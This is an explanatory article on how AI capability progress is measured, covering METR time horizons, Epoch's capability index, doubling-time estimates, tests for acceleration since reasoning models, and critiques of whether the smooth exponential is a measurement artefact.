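# Why AI progress can look like a smooth exponential while depending on many separate breakthroughs

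## What does it mean to call AI progress a smooth exponential?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, computer code and, increasingly, long series of actions on a computer. Researchers have tested the leading models from each year since 2019, and on several measures the results have improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, so they lie close to a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. People who call AI progress a "smooth exponential" usually have such a chart in mind. They often compare it to Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled regularly for decades.

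The methods behind the AI progress line kept changing. In 2019 developers got better models mainly by training larger ones on more text. By the end of 2024 every model that set a new high on one broad index was a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers, a type that had barely existed a few months earlier. The measured line has bends in it, but it looks much steadier than the jumps and lulls one might expect as new ideas arrive and wear out.

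### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. If a quantity starts at h₀ and has a doubling time of T months, then after m months it stands at

h = h₀ × 2^(m/T)

A quantity that starts at one minute and doubles every six months reaches 4 minutes after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. It gains 3 minutes in the first year and 48 in the third, so on an ordinary chart the curve looks flat at first and then steep. A logarithmic scale spaces values by their ratio, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 32 and 64. If the doubling time is a constant T months, the value h after m months satisfies log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + m/T, where h₀ is the starting value, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. A straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore means a constant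 doubling time, and an upward bend means the doubling time is getting shorter.

### The time horizon

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, Rein said that models usually do badly on a new benchmark at first, then developers improve them until their scores approach the maximum. No single benchmark can distinguish among the models of 2019 and also among those of 2025. Rein and his colleagues at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, wanted a single measure they could plot across the whole period, and they chose the time a task takes a person. Rein argued that difficulty in the everyday sense wouldn't work because models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet still struggled with errands.

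Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on the large majority. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take a working day or more. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, an average that one very slow person cannot dominate. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

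p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. So the time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

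A real case shows how the formula behaves. In the first version of the work, Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers fix the steepness. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x must be about 1.39; the natural logarithms of 59 and 15 differ by about 1.37; so β is very nearly 1. With β equal to 1 the formula shrinks to

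p = h / (h + t)

That gives 59/(59 + 120), or 33%, for a two-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour task. Each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, with no sudden drop at the horizon. The model still occasionally completes a task many times longer than its horizon.

This calculation doesn't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, criticise some of the curve's assumptions, but they stress that dates enter only when someone plots the finished estimates. The fitting doesn't force the horizons of successive models onto a straight line, but for models released from 2019 to early 2025 they fell near one, with a doubling time of about seven months.

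METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on its own. An AI system is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have the same even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who can be far slower than someone who already knows the code.

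These caveats mostly concern the height of the line, which affects a forecast much less than the slope does. Kwa and colleagues calculated both effects for OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is eight doublings longer, so at a doubling time of 218 days, AI would reach it about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the estimate of o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

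### A capability index

Time horizons rest mainly on software tasks. A capability index takes in many kinds of test and gives each model one score, estimated statistically from its results on all of them. Its basic formula is

expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the capability of the model, b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of the questions within the benchmark varies. In words, the expected score depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%.

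Neither a model's capability nor a benchmark's difficulty is known in advance, so the method infers them from each other. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. This avoids being circular because different models take some of the same tests; it would be circular if every model took a different one.

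Suppose, with a = 1 throughout, that model A takes only an easy test and scores 50%. Model B scores 88% on the same test, which puts it 2 units above A, since σ(2) is about 0.88. B also scores 50% on a hard test, so the hard test is 2 units harder than the easy one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 88%. C is therefore 2 units above B and 4 above A, even though A and C never answered the same question.

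Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores out of 6,802 possible pairs, and they left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such a model gives little information about how the benchmarks compare. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the known scores. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and flatten the slopes to match. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit again used no dates or training compute.

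Reducing a model's abilities to one number is a strong simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, the single number accounted for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the method, maintains a public version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

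The two measures are closely related. Replacing θ with log h and b with log t turns the index formula into METR's, except that the steepness varies by model in METR's version and by benchmark in Epoch's. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, whereas Epoch estimates difficulty from the models' own scores.

A steady rise in the index is linear growth, a straight line on an ordinary scale. It becomes exponential only when the index is converted into task length. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in step with the index (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and by Epoch AI's rule of thumb at the launch of the public index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. "AI progress is exponential" is therefore shorthand for saying that the length of the tasks models can do has grown exponentially. No measurement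 can settle whether task length or index points is the truer unit of capability.

### What developers change when they improve a model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of early 2025, according to Kwa and colleagues.

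Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can increase it without retraining, for instance by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Unlike pretraining, which gives a model examples to imitate, reinforcement learning needs only a way to tell good results from bad, so it can reward a solution that no human wrote.

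A breakthrough here means a technique that opens a new way to improve models. A training run ten times larger on the same recipe does not count, even if the result is impressive. Two examples of software progress from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* do count: the switch from LSTMs (an older type of neural network) to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), and the first reasoning models. The boundary is blurry. GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2, but at that size it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which gave developers something new to work with.

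The short list below dates each technique by when it became prominent in language models, though most of the ideas are older.

- 2019: GPT-2, pretraining on web text
- 2020: GPT-3, far larger pretraining and learning from examples in the prompt
- 2022: GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, further training on human demonstrations and ratings
- From 2023: synthetic data as a deliberate ingredient of pretraining
- Late 2024: o1, reasoning training and more inference compute
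- 2024–2025: reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps
- 2026: AI systems that carry out a growing share of AI research

The last entry may already be changing the slope. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings: capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution probably explained most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research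 are getting harder to measure.

### The S-curve

Few techniques keep paying off at the same rate for ever. The usual picture is an S-curve, or sigmoid: growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off towards a ceiling. The point where it stops speeding up and starts slowing down is the inflection point. (The logistic function σ has this same shape, but in the formulas above it describes how success varies with difficulty at one moment, and has nothing to do with growth over time.)

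Early on, an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period without limit, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000, the first reaches 32 after five periods and the second reaches 31. Real measurements scatter by far more than that difference. After ten periods, the first has reached 1,024, while the second has just passed its inflection point and is only at 506. This is partly why METR doesn't fit an S-curve to the time horizons. METR notes that with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences in the measurements can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

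## How steady has measured progress been since 2019?

The time horizons show no sign yet of levelling off into an S-curve, and if anything, their growth has sped up. The horizon of frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2023 and has doubled roughly every three to four months since 2024. Two exponentials with different growth rates describe the record better than a single one does, and the change in rate came close to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

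### Seven months per doubling

The claim of a steady exponential rests on 170 tasks that Kwa and colleagues put together from three collections. Sixty-six of them take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, short enough to measure differences among the weak models of 2019 to 2022. About 97 others take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven hard problems in machine-learning research take eight hours each. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had only their own estimates of how long a person would take.

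On these tasks, GPT-2, from February 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is 3,300 times as long, or a little under twelve doublings in 74 months. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days.

The researchers resampled their data 10,000 times to see how much that estimate depended on chance, picking at random from the families of similar tasks, then from the tasks within each family, then from the runs on each task. The 95% interval ran from 166 to 240 days. The horizon of any single model is far less certain, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon without changing the slope of the trend.

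The slope also hardly depends on the success rate one chooses. At 80% success the doubling time was 204 days. In the first version of the paper the two figures were 212 and 213 days, as Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Setting p to 0.8 in the time-horizon formula shows what the match means:

log h₈₀ = log h₅₀ − 1.39/β

Here h₅₀ and h₈₀ are the horizons at 50% and 80% success, and the logarithms are natural. If β stays the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two lines run parallel. They do run parallel, so success falls off with task length about as steeply for new models as for old ones. Ord concludes from this that if AI can do a task half the time now, it should be able to do it 80% of the time about 14 months, or two doublings, later.

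The fit's high R² of 0.98 can't rule out a substantial bend near the end. R² is a poor guide to whether a trend is steady, because almost anything that climbs a long way will lie close to some rising line. If a horizon doubled every seven months for five years and then every four months for the next 14 months, a single straight line through evenly spaced, error-free readings on a log scale would still have an R² of about 0.99.

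Kwa and colleagues saw hints that progress had sped up. o3 lay further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the 2024 models on their own gave a doubling time of 143 days. The researchers put little weight on the recent trend, since only seven frontier models came out in 2024 and early 2025. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to public code, gave a shorter doubling time of around 70 days. They had reason to distrust that figure too, because the benchmark's human completion times are estimates that seem too low for the easiest tasks, which would lower the horizons of weak models and exaggerate the growth.

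### A steeper line after 2023

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. His figure for 2024 is well above Kwa and colleagues' 143 days. A single year contains too few models to estimate its slope precisely. GPT-5 reached a horizon of a little over two hours, though he had seen decent arguments that developers' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning would bring much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by that summer. Several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had also finished by then, but neither they nor the additional reinforcement learning produced a very large jump.

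In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the whole test. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and corrected or re-timed 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had completed only five of the 31 while being timed. METR ran 14 models on the new set and found that the time horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

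Over the full period from 2019, using the old estimates for the three earliest models, the doubling time was 196 days, or about six and a half months, the same as on the old tasks. That average combines quite different speeds. From GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, in March 2023, the horizon grew from 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes, which is 6.7 doublings in 49 months, or one every seven months. From that GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every five months.

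Some of the extra steepness comes from the new tasks. On the old ones, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, a difference of 5.7 doublings. The revision added about 0.8 of a doubling, and four-fifths of that came from a lower estimate for GPT-4 rather than a higher one for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so that the revised trend measures a slightly different quantity. Growth on the old tasks was also faster in the later years, with a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the change of tasks explains only part of the acceleration.

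The human times are another possible weak point, because METR's fit treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. One untested bias is that stronger people may have tended to get the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

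Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling represents the same amount of improvement. In their reanalysis of METR's data, tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon fell within that easier range, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was just past it at 39 minutes. On this view, the doublings of 2023 and 2024 required less real improvement than those since. The bend in the trend would remain, but it would come later and be sharper.

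### Longer tasks and judgment tasks in 2026

Early in 2026 the best models began to exceed what METR's test could measure reliably. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double its predecessor's. She didn't take the number literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, its score depends on the few long ones that remain. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

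Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement on 20 November 2026. Its tasks are far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The main uncertainty is in the human times, most of which are estimates because few people will spend several weeks on a timed test.

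Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the old pace. A 40-hour week is 2.9 doublings above the 320 minutes of Opus 4.5. At seven months per doubling, frontier models would have reached it in mid-2027, but they reached it within a year of Opus 4.5. For growth to match the old pace, the estimates would have to be more than twice the true values.

| Measurement | Models from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
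|---|---|---|---|
| Paper of March 2025, revised | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with old estimates for the earliest models | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | recent frontier models | about 110 days | 10 times |

The last figure lies between the two before it, so it continues the faster trend and doesn't show a third, even faster one. But the recent speed-up at Anthropic that Mowshowitz describes could be the start of one.

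METR also tested models on work that no program can grade. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

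That is improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. There are few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

Other evidence suggests that horizons on everyday work are much shorter. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published to estimate horizons on real work at 80% success. Faisal reports that Naam got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating METR's chart gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

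Gaps like these concern the height of the trend line, and a lower line can rise just as fast. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", which covers things like limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. In 2025 they found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. It is unclear whether the same holds for research judgment, because no comparable data series goes back far enough.

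### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A shorter doubling time for recent models doesn't by itself establish a bend. A curve that steepens gradually would give the same result, and so would a lucky run of strong releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from April, is a more direct test. It pits eight curves against one another on four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
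- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from Time Horizon 1.1
- an index of mathematical ability that Epoch built from several sets of competition and research-level problems
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model in the series, and the other letters are numbers estimated by fitting the formulas to the data.

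| Curve | Formula | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt | a constant pace throughout |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | at most one change of pace, at a date the data pick out |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | very gentle acceleration |
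| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | acceleration at a strength set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | growth that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | growth that becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

For the time horizon, y is a logarithm, so "one line" means the horizon grows exponentially. The table's "exponential" curve means it grows double exponentially, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

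Epoch scored the curves on how well they predicted data that hadn't been used to fit them. Comparing their fit to past data would have been unfair, because a quadratic becomes a straight line when c is zero and so always fits at least as well as the line, even if the extra curvature only follows noise. For the time horizon, Epoch first fitted every curve to models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next model, refitted all the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. The score was the typical size of the error (the root mean square) over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch had chosen the six-month window beforehand, as a compromise between making a real forecast and working with a short stretch of data.

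They also checked whether the answer depended on which models they counted. They repeated the analysis with only the record-breaking releases, then with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also used two versions of daily values, one of which draws a straight line from each record to the next so that more frequent releases don't automatically look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four cases. Finally, they dropped single models or short blocks of days to see whether another curve would rank first.

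On three of the four measures, the data fit best when reasoning models had their own trend line. That line started above the earlier trend and was roughly two to three times as steep. A one-off jump brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while doubling the slope halves the wait for each one.

The result is good evidence against a constant pace since 2023, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the change. On each individual measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The reasoning split also had an advantage because it used labels the analysts had given every model, while the smooth curves were based only on dates. But the same simple split predicted best on three measures, which counts in its favour.

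The label covers more than one change. Within a few months, developers began training models to reason, used more reinforcement learning and spent more computation on each answer. Epoch's data can't separate the effects of these related techniques. Still, the trend changed just when a new kind of model appeared, which we would have no reason to expect if progress came from so many small, independent improvements that no single one mattered.

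### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because of the test's restrictions, which allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other settings, so its benefits may not carry over to this one.

That explanation is plausible, but there is little data to test it. The WeirdML series has only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the older slope is uncertain and a change in it would be easy to miss. The first cut-off for its forecasts was January 2025, when the earliest reasoning models were already out. WeirdML could be a real exception, or progress on it could have sped up too little for this test to detect.

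Epoch gives a similar caution about its three positive results, which all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both subjects, and reinforcement learning is easy to apply to them because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up nearly as much where answers are harder to check. The results from METR's judgment tasks are consistent with that possibility but can't confirm it, because they provide little evidence of how fast models were improving at such work before 2024. A proper test would need a benchmark of hard-to-check work with results for models from both before and after reasoning training was introduced. Epoch found that few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models, even in programming and mathematics.

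## How much of the smoothness comes from the way capability is measured?

Results on a single benchmark rarely look steady. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a reasoning test of small interactive environments. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1% at the launch in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the change in setup alone raised its score by about 30 points.

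A score can leap like this, after months of near-failure, even when capability improves steadily. In the formula behind the capability index, the score is σ(a × (θ − b)), where θ is the model's capability and b is the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose θ had risen at a constant rate from March to November, taking the score from 1% to 79%. The formula then gives hypothetical scores of about 4% in May, 16% in July and 46% in September.

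### Averaging over many tasks

An average over tasks of very different difficulty turns many separate jumps into a slope. In the extreme case, a model always completes the tasks whose difficulty is below its capability θ and never completes the others. Then

average score = (number of tasks with difficulty below θ) / (total number of tasks)

If the difficulties are evenly spaced, the average rises evenly with θ, although the result on each task goes straight from 0 to 1.

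METR's tasks come fairly close to that extreme. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, with success probabilities taken from a METR-style curve, that figure would be only about 60%.

The spacing of the tasks therefore matters, and there are few tasks at some lengths. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the LessWrong user shash42 counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the results of the best models at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four hours. The fitted curve replaced that sudden drop with a gradual decline and put the model's horizon at 59 minutes.

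Averaging only evens out jumps that happen at different times. If a new technique made models much better at every task, the average would jump too. METR's tasks are similar enough that a shared jump should be visible. They average 3.2 on METR's 16-point messiness scale and none exceeds 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and they all have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope. The average shows no huge jump, which is some evidence that ability at tidy, checkable work really did rise gradually. It is little evidence about messier work, because the suite contains little of it.

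### Records, release dates and logarithms

The trend line includes only frontier models, meaning those that set a record when they came out. It leaves out disappointing releases that fell short of the record but still includes breakthroughs, so this selection hides setbacks much more than leaps. When Epoch chose the models in other ways, its test of eight curves led to the same broad conclusions.

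However, release schedules can hide leaps. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) imagines a developer that already has a far better model and could release it all at once or as 100 small upgrades. The small upgrades would turn what would have been a leap on a chart of capability into a steady climb. Staggered releases by several developers have a similar effect.

METR publishes a model's horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, so some models are missing from the chart. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If the models that are hardest to measure are also furthest from the trend, leaving them out makes the trend look smoother than it is.

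A logarithmic axis also makes errors look small. The range from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is about 13 doublings, so a twofold error in a model's horizon moves its point by only about a thirteenth of the chart's height, even though a doubling represents several months of progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, whose confidence intervals overlap substantially although the newer model was obviously more capable. Measurements this rough can establish a trend over several years, but they can't show whether progress within one year was steady or came in bursts.

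### Does any scale have equal steps?

Lewis's main argument is that the vertical axis, AI capability, has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. We need such a scale to say that progress is exponential or speeding up. A measure can rank models correctly even if its units differ in size. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

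He shows that if minutes of time horizon measured capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. By METR's later figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426. The same is true of any exponential, because each doubling adds as much as the total reached before it. On a logarithmic axis, the step is 1.3 doublings, which looks like only an unusually good release.

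Lewis also found much the same trend in METR's results without using a logarithm. The percentage of tasks that models complete rose in a roughly straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper one afterwards. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points, so the same results show linear growth in the score and exponential growth in the horizon.

He suggests that the exponential comes from how people work. Research on human response times typically finds that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task relative to their ability. A mathematics student might spend an hour on an exam question that would take another educated adult weeks with the textbooks, yet few would call the student hundreds of times more capable. If this is right, steady gains in an AI system's ability will appear as exponential gains when we measure them in human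 working time.

A capability index has a similar problem, because the spacing between its scores depends on the logistic function, which Epoch uses by convention. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with cut-offs at both ends, and it fitted the benchmark scores just as well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

Even two measures in the same unit can give very different growth rates. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The gap follows from the geometry of the two success curves. If success falls with task length at a steepness β for the model and βₕ for people, the curves cross at a length t* given by

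log t* = (β × log h − βₕ × log hₕ) / (β − βₕ)

where h and hₕ are the 50% horizons of the model and of people. Whenever log h rises by one unit, log t* rises by β/(β − βₕ) units. If human success falls 72% as steeply as the model's, that factor is about 3.6, enough to explain the difference between the two doubling times.

Lewis's argument weakens the claim that progress is exponential more than the claim that it is smooth. Switching from minutes to doublings or percentage points bends the whole curve gradually, so it would hide a sudden leap between two neighbouring models only if the new scale compressed exactly that stretch. The record also looks about equally regular in doublings and in percentage points, so its regularity doesn't depend on a particular choice of unit.

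The acceleration in 2024 is more doubtful, because a change in the tests could have produced it. About a quarter of METR's tasks take people 30 seconds or less, and most of the others come from a separate collection of longer tasks. Longer tasks involve more steps, which magnifies small differences between models. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of getting ten steps right in a row from 35% to 60%. Once models had mastered the short tasks, steady improvement would have produced a steeper line. Lewis sees a similar change in Epoch's index. The benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't combine old and new tests.

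Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". The index formula gives each benchmark its own slope, which may already correct for the difference in sharpness. The timing is also a problem in METR's data, because the fastest growth came after March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes was already well beyond the longest of the short tasks.

### When a tenfold gain is easy

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. Using the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, they estimated how difficulty actually varies with human time:

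log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, α reflects the model's ability, t is the human time, β is a slope shared by all models, and f can be any smooth curve that never falls. The 79 families of similar tasks were divided into five groups, and the results in each group were predicted from the other four. The flexible curve did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

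The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model's horizon can easily grow tenfold within that range. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task.

Measured in corrected minutes, progress would look less regular, with a rapid rise through the flat stretch. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart seems to record ability well, though the minutes on its axis are somewhat misleading. The smooth line therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with time.

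The ability scores also show much the same acceleration, because they follow METR's horizons so closely. This doesn't refute Lewis's suspicion that the acceleration came from the tests, because his argument depends on short and long tasks having different slopes, and Nguyen and Fithian's model uses the same slope for both.

### How much the corrections change the trend

The long-run doubling time hardly changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It also barely changed when METR revised its tasks in January 2026, even though the horizons of individual models changed by as much as 57%.

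Some of this agreement is less significant than it looks. The old and new versions of METR's data share 155 tasks, so neither independently replicates the other, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes. The close match between the 50% and 80% trends is also weak confirmation. METR explained in a January 2026 note on the method's limitations that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, too few to estimate the two horizons separately. As a result, better performance can lower a model's estimated horizon. Lewis reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed cuts its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

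METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) drew on nine existing benchmarks and found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The rates differed widely, however, and the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about 0.6 times a year. Nathan Witkin, a critic of the METR chart, replied on the news site Transformer that these benchmarks share the chart's weaknesses: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic, and developers train their models heavily for all of them. Benchmarks with errors in the same direction can show similar trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the benchmarks were independent.

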